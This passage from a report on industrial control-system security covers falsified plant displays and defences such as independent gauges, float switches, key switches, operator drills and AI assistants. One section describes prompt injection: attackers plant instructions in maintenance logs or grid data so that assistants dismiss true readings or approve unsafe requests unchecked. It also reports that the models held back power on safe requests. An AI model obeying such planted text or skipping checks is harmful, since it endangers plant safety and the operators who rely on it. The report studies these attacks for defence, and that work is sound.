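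This good result depended on the meters. Xia did not test the language models without them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would have noticed anything wrong in the solar reports alone. The simple program, the nearest comparison, failed every time. The attacker also did not adapt the false data to the models' checks.

### Instructions hidden in text

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in text that a language model will read. The model receives the user's question and the plant's documents together as text, and it may follow an instruction from either. The attacker's instruction could be in a maintenance log, a supplier's manual, an alarm message or a tag (the label that identifies a reading).

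An attacker can use planted text to discredit readings they can't falsify. Suppose an attacker can falsify the example tank's level but not its flows. When the outlet closes, the outflow reading drops to zero and contradicts the steady level. But if the attacker has also logged the outflow meter as faulty, with an instruction to ignore it, the assistant may dismiss the one reading that reveals the problem. A person could make the same mistake, but might first ask the technician who supposedly wrote the entry.

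Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, ran 3,000 trials of prompt injection on five models that produced industrial documents. In one of the six tasks, a model wrote maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Across all tasks, 65 percent of the attacks succeeded. In the maintenance task, instructions to replace true information with false succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for instructions to leave information out.

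Three small open models followed more than 80 percent of the planted instructions, GPT-4o followed 56 percent, and a Claude Sonnet model followed 11 percent. But the Claude model followed 45 percent of the instructions to falsify information. Watson and colleagues suggest that such instructions succeed because they resemble an ordinary request to correct an error. Instructions hidden in a source document worked 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those added to the end of the prompt.

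The documents were synthetic, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if certain text appeared in the output. They did not test whether a maintenance worker would have noticed the error. Newer models may also resist these attacks better. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies attacks through IT security logs, reports that commercial models now largely resist direct commands.

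In a subtler test, Xia added a note to the grid data stating that verification was not required. One Claude model approved two of the 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Another approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them at the point where the grid simulation predicted the largest voltage rise. The third approved none. When Xia put checking rules into the models' own instructions, the note no longer led to any violations.

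Attackers can also send a series of messages, adapting each one to the previous response. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), between 8.7 and 12.1 percent of such attacks caused a simulated nuclear plant run by language models to lose a critical safety function.

Neither Watson and colleagues nor Xia planted instructions in a PLC's tags or alarm messages. Their results make such an attack plausible but don't show how often it would work.

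### Answers from old values

An assistant may also lose its connection to the plant. If its software then supplies the last stored value without a timestamp, the model can't distinguish it from a current reading. Suppose the link fails at 10:00, just as the example tank's outlet closes. An operator who asks for the level at 10:04 gets the answer 3.0 m, but the real level is 3.8 m and the tank will overflow in a minute.

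No published experiment appears to have frozen the data feed of a control-room assistant and counted the wrong answers. The nearest evidence from power grids is *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026), which simulated a chain of AI programs that forecast demand, estimated voltages and chose settings for batteries and solar plants every 15 minutes. The last program in such a chain can be a language model.

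Bahi and Masrur inserted errors, including old values, into the programs' messages. Their detector checked each message against the grid's physics and the available meter readings, but it missed most of the outdated messages whose values agreed with one another. Old readings from a normal hour still look normal, as they do in a replay attack.

*RIVA* (2026) tests AI agents that manage computer systems. It makes some monitoring tools return empty results without an error message, as if they had worked normally. Plants could adapt this test, but their version should return the last good value instead, because a missing number is easier to notice than an old one.

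*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on data centres, warns against silently replacing missing data with the last good values. It also notes that power meters may update every 30 seconds and water readings only every hour. An assistant that compares such sources without checking when each reading was taken may find a false contradiction or miss a real one.

### When an assistant can expose a deception

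The main argument for assistants is that they can compare many readings, maintenance records and weather reports at once. Suppose an attacker closes the example tank's outlet and falsifies the level and outflow readings so that they agree. The electricity supplier's meter shows that the pump downstream has stopped, but the maintenance schedule lists no work on it, and the weather is hot, so people would normally be using more water. An operator watching the tank display would see none of this, but an assistant with access to all of it could report that the outflow reading is probably wrong.

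The assistant can do this only because the attacker does not control the electricity meter. If all its data came through the compromised SCADA server, the attacker could also falsify the pump's power reading, and the assistant would find more agreement instead of a contradiction. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) similarly notes that correlated sensors in computer networks may agree and still be wrong.

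Xia measured how much independent data can help an automatic check. The check took readings from up to four customers' meters, added the predicted voltage rise to each, and rejected the request if any total was above the limit. In the example, the meter would show 104.2 percent, so the predicted total would be 105.4 percent. With a small trial step before each full change, the check let through 3 percent of the unsafe requests instead of 95 percent. It also rejected 22 percent of the safe requests, all of them within 1 percent of the limit.

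Independent data helps much less when it is used as one more input. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator, the error at those meters fell by only about a sixth, because the estimator also had to fit the false reports. A language model that weighs all its sources equally might have the same weakness, though Xia did not test this.

Independent meters can still share an error with the rest of the system. In another set of trials, the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase of the three-phase grid, and the meters' labels came from the same records. The language models then caused violations in five of 69 decisions on unsafe requests.

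The models also held back power when nothing was wrong. They released 68 to 76 percent of the solar power in the safe requests, compared with 96 percent for a program that relied on the estimate but had to pass the independent check. Xia did not compare the models with human operators, so it is plausible but unproven that an assistant would detect what a person misses.

### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

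CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. Under this advice, an assistant could summarise alarms but should not decide whether to override a shutdown.

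The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and holds people responsible for safety. Owners should define when a plant must stop relying on AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also prefer systems that send data from the OT network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. This makes it harder for an intruder to reach the controllers through the assistant, but the exported data could still be false.

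Human approval has the same weakness as an automatic check that uses the same data as the assistant. An operator who compares a recommendation with a falsified screen will find that they agree. CISA partly addresses this by advising plants to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

Manual control may also be hard to sustain. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The Ukrainian power companies had to operate manually for months after the 2015 attack.

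On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published further guidance, this time on AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. The guidance warns that agents may gain excessive access and that it may be unclear who is accountable for their actions. It advises organisations to start with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

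### Whether operators check the advice

In 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills they need to run a plant without it. The guidance includes no figures, and no published study appears to have measured how often control-room operators check a language model's advice before acting on it.

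Operators sometimes trust a misleading display over other evidence, as they did at Three Mile Island and FirstEnergy. They may treat an assistant's written advice differently, and they may check a new assistant more carefully than one that has been right for months.

Checking also takes time. At 20 seconds per alarm, an operator would need more than five and a half hours to verify a summary of a 1,000-alarm flood. In practice the operator would have to trust most of the summary, since it is meant to save them from reading every alarm.

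The language models in Xia's experiments usually checked, but the planted note showed that they didn't do so reliably. In a further trial, Xia gave two of the models the independent check as an optional tool, and they used it in 93 and 100 percent of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, almost all of which came from requests that the check had wrongly passed. These results can't show what human operators would do. Researchers could test this by giving operators false advice in a training simulator and recording whether they consult an independent instrument before acting.

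## Checking the display against the plant: independent sensors, logic checks and drills

A check on a display, whether a person or an AI assistant makes it, helps only if the attacker who altered the display can't also alter the check. A second screen on the same server fails this test, and so does a detector that reads the same sensors. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Manipulation of View* (2025), no standard method exists for detecting a falsified view. Plants therefore have to combine several partial checks, each relying on something the attacker probably doesn't control.

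### Local gauges and separate sensors

The simplest way to get an independent reading is to take it at the equipment. A sight glass is a transparent tube on the side of a tank that fills to the same level as the tank, and nobody can alter it over a network. A digital display beside the tank is less trustworthy if it gets its number from the PLC, or from a small controller that an attacker has recalibrated, as Langner thinks happened at Natanz.

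Site visits catch slow attacks better than fast ones. If the example tank's outlet closes, the tank overflows in five minutes, and a daily visit is almost useless. In the slow-drift attack, the tank takes 200 minutes to overflow, so a worker who visits every eight hours has a 42 percent chance of arriving before it does. Visiting every two hours guarantees that the worker arrives before the overflow, but at half an hour per visit this takes six hours of labour a day for one tank. The worker also has to compare the sight glass with the number in the control room, since 3.6 m looks like an ordinary level to someone who doesn't know that the screen shows 3.0 m.

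A second level gauge allows the same comparison to run continuously. It should send its readings to its own display over a one-way link, often called a data diode, which has only a transmitter at the gauge end and only a receiver at the display end. An intruder who breaks into the display computer then can't send anything back to the gauge. But the intruder can still falsify what that computer shows, so the computer has to stay off the network it is meant to check. If the utility feeds the second gauge into the SCADA server for convenience, an attacker there can falsify both readings.

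If the alarm is set to go off at a difference of 10 cm, the second gauge would expose a closed outlet after 30 seconds and the slow drift after 20 minutes. It would not detect a doubled dose of disinfectant, which needs its own sensor. The utility has to buy, calibrate and maintain each extra instrument, and every one can raise false alarms. Xia's check against customers' meters, for instance, stopped almost all the unsafe requests but also blocked about a fifth of the safe ones.

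### Power draw, vibration and radio emissions

A machine's power draw and vibration also show what it is doing. A stopped pump draws no power, and a rotor's vibration changes with its speed. A current meter with its own display, clamped around a pump's cable, would show that the pump had stopped even if the SCADA screen showed it running. The meter would not show how full the tank was, and a pump that is drawing power may still be pushing against a closed valve.

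A PLC's circuits emit weak radio waves whose pattern depends on the instructions the PLC is carrying out. Han, Etigowni and colleagues (2017), in *Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!*, used these emissions to check which program a commercial Allen-Bradley PLC was running. Their antenna was a microphone with the sound capsule removed, held a millimetre from one of the PLC's chips. They made 100 recordings of each legitimate path through a program and trained a neural network to recognise them. If a later run matches none of the known paths, the monitor raises an alarm.

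Across ten programs, the network told legitimate paths apart with an average accuracy of 98.9 percent, compared with 58 percent for an older statistical method given the same processed signals. For malicious code, Han and colleagues report a score that means a random malicious run would rank as more suspicious than a random normal one about 99 times in 100. That is a very good laboratory result, but a PLC may run its program ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day. If even 0.1 percent of normal runs looked suspicious, the monitor would flag 864 of them daily, so it would probably have to wait for several mismatches in a row before raising an alarm.

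The monitor has no electrical connection to the PLC, so malware in the PLC can't infect it. But it learns the legitimate program by capturing what engineers load over the network, and Han and colleagues assume that this connection is secure. The 2026 attackers loaded altered programs into PLCs remotely, and a monitor that had learned such a program as its reference would not flag it. The monitor also can't detect forged sensor readings, because the PLC then runs the correct program on false numbers. The antenna is cheap, but engineers have to place it inside or very near each PLC and retrain the network whenever the program changes.

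### Hard-wired trips

A float switch wired to the inlet valve works even if no one notices a discrepancy. On the example tank, a switch set at 3.8 m would stop a sudden rise, and it would stop the slow drift after 160 minutes. An intruder would have to visit the tank to disable it.

The switch protects only against overfilling, not against an attacker who empties the tank or changes the water's chemistry. It can also fail unnoticed, as the one at Buncefield did, so someone has to lift the float regularly and confirm that the valve closes. If the float sticks in the raised position, it cuts off the supply.

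### Trusted copies and key switches

Operators can't tell from gauges that an attacker has disabled an alarm, because every reading may still be correct. The FBI and its partners therefore advise utilities to compare the program running in each PLC with a known good copy, both by eye and with the manufacturer's checking tools. The comparison should cover the reusable blocks and the settings that connect inputs and outputs to the program.

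The trusted copy has to be out of the attacker's reach, so the agencies recommend keeping backups offline. The computer that makes the comparison must also be clean, since machines infected with Stuxnet showed engineers the original program. Even a clean computer may receive a false copy of the program if the attacker has replaced the PLC's firmware. The method also misses forged sensor readings, and it detects an altered program only when someone runs the comparison. If that happens monthly, an altered program stays in place for two weeks on average. Engineers must also update the trusted copy after every legitimate change, or the next comparison will raise a false alarm.

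Many PLCs have a physical key switch that blocks remote changes to the program. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency recommend leaving it in the "run" position except during updates. Staff should check the program before they turn the key to "run", because the switch protects whatever the PLC has loaded, including an attacker's version. Some PLCs have only a software setting for this, which is weaker because an intruder with the right password may be able to change it.

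A key switch fits the principle almost perfectly, since nobody can turn it remotely. But operators still need to change targets and start pumps while the PLC is running, so an intruder who controls their screens can do the same. The switch also doesn't protect against a falsified display. Its main drawback is the travel it requires. If a utility has 20 pumping stations and each takes an hour to reach and update, a program change that an engineer could make from a desk in one morning takes half a working week. Engineers therefore have a strong incentive to leave the key in the position that allows program changes, as someone had at the Saudi plant in 2017.

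### How crews respond to false readings

Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) point out in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* that backup instruments help only if operators turn to them when the main ones fail. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from nuclear simulators. At Halden in Norway, researchers put 14 crews of licensed reactor operators through simulated accidents in which some readings were false or missing. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, each crew faced four scenarios in a partly random order, which limited the effect of practice. The false readings came from simulated equipment faults rather than attacks, but an attacker could have produced the same displays.

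*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports the results, along with those of a smaller American study with four crews:

| What the crews saw | What they had to do | Crews that failed | Failures in the comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partly open relief valve shown as closed | Shut the valve behind it within five minutes | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7, with the valve shown as open |
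| No radiation readings from the steam side | Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14, with readings |
| Two of three water levels stuck above the limit for action | Start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10, with true levels |
| A normal flow of water that never arrived, but true levels | Start emergency cooling within 45 minutes | 0 of 4 | No comparison |

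The relief valve accident gives the cleanest comparison because the two groups differed only in what the display showed. If the display had made no difference, all seven failures would have fallen in the group with the manipulated display by chance about once in 3,400 trials. The fault closely resembles the one at Three Mile Island.

The other two Halden comparisons are harder to interpret because the crews also faced equipment faults. Those without radiation readings had to deal with a broken steam line, and those with stuck level readings had a weak pump that made another remedy look possible. The stuck readings were especially misleading because the written procedure required crews to act when the level fell below 12 percent, and two of the three gauges never showed a level that low. All seven late crews still started the cooling within 25 minutes of the steam generators running dry. The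 time limits were also stricter than those safety analysts normally use.

In the American study, a wrongly positioned valve diverted the water while the flow meter showed a full supply. All four crews still acted in time. The fault had not affected the independent water level readings, so the crews could see the levels falling despite the false flow reading. Four crews are too few to prove that an independent reading helps operators catch a false one, but their success is consistent with that principle.

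*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes an experiment that imitated an attack more directly. Two experienced operators dealt with reactor coolant leaks while the displays falsely showed normal conditions. The researchers expected the plant to become less safe, but its core had enough cooling in every run. The operators followed their procedures without first diagnosing the fault, and in some runs the automatic safety systems acted before they did (Adams, 2019, a presentation of the results under the same title). The operators noticed inconsistent readings and once joked that "it could be a cyber-attack". The experiment can't give a detection rate because it tested only one crew of two people. It also left the safety systems working, which an attacker like the one in Saudi Arabia would try to prevent.

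Operators may notice that something is wrong without suspecting an attack. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study in which a simulated intruder raised the steam pressure and froze the pressure readings. The operator realised from experience that the plant was behaving oddly, but did not think of sabotage. After learning that an attack was possible, the operator began to doubt other information too.

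*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023), a later study, tested whether a warning helps. Eight nuclear operators each went through four scenarios with faults that could have been technical or malicious, and received a warning about a possible cyber incident before the last two. Three of the eight raised security concerns, four times in all and always after the warning, which amounts to at most a quarter of the runs that followed it. The warning made no significant difference to their self-rated workload, confidence or understanding. In a separate exercise, five air traffic controllers saw aircraft with wrong altitudes, but suspected an attack only in the last scenario, where the intruders' changes were obvious.

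Grid dispatchers have even less time to consider whether they are under attack. *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid* found through interviews that they can't examine an incident for signs of an attack during their first response. Training may help them recover afterwards. In a 2006 pilot class, experienced operators from the Bonneville Power Administration, an American power agency, faced faulty instruments and faked signals in a simulator. After lessons on how hackers could falsify data, they found problems faster in a second session, although their responses varied widely. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

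An operator can shut a plant down safely without identifying an attacker. Suspecting an attack matters more afterwards, when staff must decide which instruments to rely on and whether to trust the control system again. Staff at the Polish heat and power plant, for example, restarted it while the intruders were still in its systems.

### RADICS: restarting a grid with data nobody trusts

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested such a recovery on live power lines. Its RADICS programme began in 2016 and developed tools for a black start during a cyberattack, according to the University of Illinois' *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online*. In a black start, a utility restarts a dead part of the grid without drawing power from the surrounding grid. The goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily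 Energy Insider.

Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, told DARPA (2021) that false data would hinder this work. If a dead substation appears live on the screen, nobody goes to restore it, and the whole area it serves can stay dark.

*DARPA Mimics Power Grid Cyber Attack Through ‘Black Start’ Exercise* (Edwards, 2018) reports that at least 100 people took part in an exercise on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York, from 1 to 7 November 2018. DARPA had isolated part of the island's grid. According to Defense One (2018), the scenario was that an attack had blacked out the country for weeks, and grid operators had to route power from one substation to the next while researchers helped them keep the working utility free of malware. CyberScoop describes two mock utilities that, under continuing attack, restarted from a generator and then had to synchronise their systems by matching the rhythm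 of their alternating currents before connecting them.

The organisers wanted the tools to fail, and Weiss told E&E News in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* that they pushed seven research projects until each reached its limits. Tim Yardley, whose team built the test grid, said in the University of Illinois' *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* that some tools depended on assumptions that would probably not hold in a real restoration. An engineer on the programme told Energy Cast in *Intelligence Island* that planners even had to ask whether there would be any internet access.

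A more promising approach was to bypass the utility's own communications. According to T&D World, America's rural electric cooperatives tried out a system that combines sensors with network monitoring to show the state of the grid when it and its usual links are down. A sensor with its own battery and radio could show that a line was dead even if the SCADA server reported it as live. By October 2020, participants were restoring a chain of portable substations on the island, and DARPA said the programme's tools helped responders determine the grid's true state.

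That is DARPA's judgement of its own programme. The exercises show that crews can rebuild a small grid under attack when the developers of the tools are there to help. A utility restarting thousands of kilometres of line would have fewer experts per substation, and its staff would be using most of the tools for the first time.

### Manual operation as a skill that fades

When operators cannot trust any display, often their only remaining option is to run the plant by hand. In July 2026 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency advised utilities to "practice and maintain" this ability and to routinely test their backups, standby systems and fail-safe mechanisms, but their notice does not specify how often.

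The ability to operate a plant manually fades as valve handwheels seize, drawings go out of date, and the people who remember the plant before automation retire. Storms and breakdowns had kept Ukraine's crews in practice before 2015, but a utility with reliable equipment needs drills to get that practice.

A useful drill would begin with a false reading instead of a blank screen, because deciding to stop trusting the display is part of the task. Staff would then have to reach each site without help from SCADA, find the right valve, move it, and report by radio or telephone. They also need to know in advance which gauges don't depend on the PLC, because someone who distrusts every instrument can't run a plant. Nystad's operator, for example, started to doubt other readings after hearing of an attack. The drill should last into a second shift and end with staff checking an offline backup and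 reloading a PLC from it.

Staffing remains a limit however much people practice. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at one site around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sickness. Five such sites need 21 people. More storage reduces that number. The example tank runs dry in 15 minutes if its inlet closes, so someone has to stay beside it, but a tower holding 480 m³ would last 20 hours at the same demand, so one worker could drive between several towers.

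Operators can't run some processes by hand. A protective relay has to disconnect a short circuit in a fraction of a second, and a turbine that loses its load can reach a dangerous speed before anyone gets to a valve. Staff should practise shutting down such equipment safely, and the utility needs a plan for doing without the equipment's output.

### Cyber-informed engineering

Drills and checks deal with an attack after it has begun. Cyber-informed engineering, an approach developed at Idaho National Laboratory, is meant to limit the damage at the design stage. Engineers assume that an intruder already controls the digital equipment, list the worst things the intruder could make the plant do, and change the physical design to make those things impossible or less harmful. The US Department of Energy published a national strategy for the approach in 2022.

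For the example tank, the worst outcome might be a flooded building. An overflow pipe that can carry 0.4 m³ a minute to a drain prevents this, whatever the PLC does or the screen shows. For a waterworks that uses 20 litres of disinfectant a day, engineers could choose a dosing pump that can deliver at most 25 litres a day. An attacker with full control could then raise the dose by no more than a quarter.

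Neither change reveals the deception, so water may pour down the drain for days while the screen shows a steady 3.0 m. The smaller pump also leaves less capacity for a hot summer or a contaminated well, when operators may need a higher dose. The approach works best where a single physical limit can rule out a clear disaster, and it costs least in a new plant, where engineers have to choose a pump and a pipe anyway. It can't guarantee that a service keeps running, because an overflow pipe doesn't help a town if an attacker has closed the inlet valve.

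### What a small utility can afford

The usual objection to these measures is that small utilities lack the money and staff. Water Online's *From Compliance To Resilience* reports that CISA has repeatedly warned that water systems often lack the resources and technical capacity for rigorous security. The problem became more pressing after the July 2026 attacks, which utilities in at least a dozen states eventually reported, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*.

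The objection is sound for some measures. A town with two waterworks employees can't staff its sites around the clock or train a neural network on its PLC's radio emissions. Other measures require few resources, such as turning a key, storing a backup in a drawer, reading a sight glass during an existing visit, or testing a float switch. The town could start with the float switch and the key, because they keep working when nobody is watching.

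Even cheap measures require technical knowledge. For example, someone has to confirm that a PLC's program is clean before locking it in, and many small utilities leave that to a contractor. The FBI and its partners therefore advise utilities to discuss the threat with their service providers. CISA also scans utilities' internet connections for free, which can reveal an exposed PLC but can't detect a false reading.

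The same agencies place the final responsibility on manufacturers. They want PLCs that don't expose their controls to the internet by default and that include basic security features at no extra charge. These changes would help small utilities most, but would do little for PLCs already in service. A town with one well, one pump and one tower has an advantage over a refinery or power grid because it can often run its equipment by hand, if someone has tried doing so recently.
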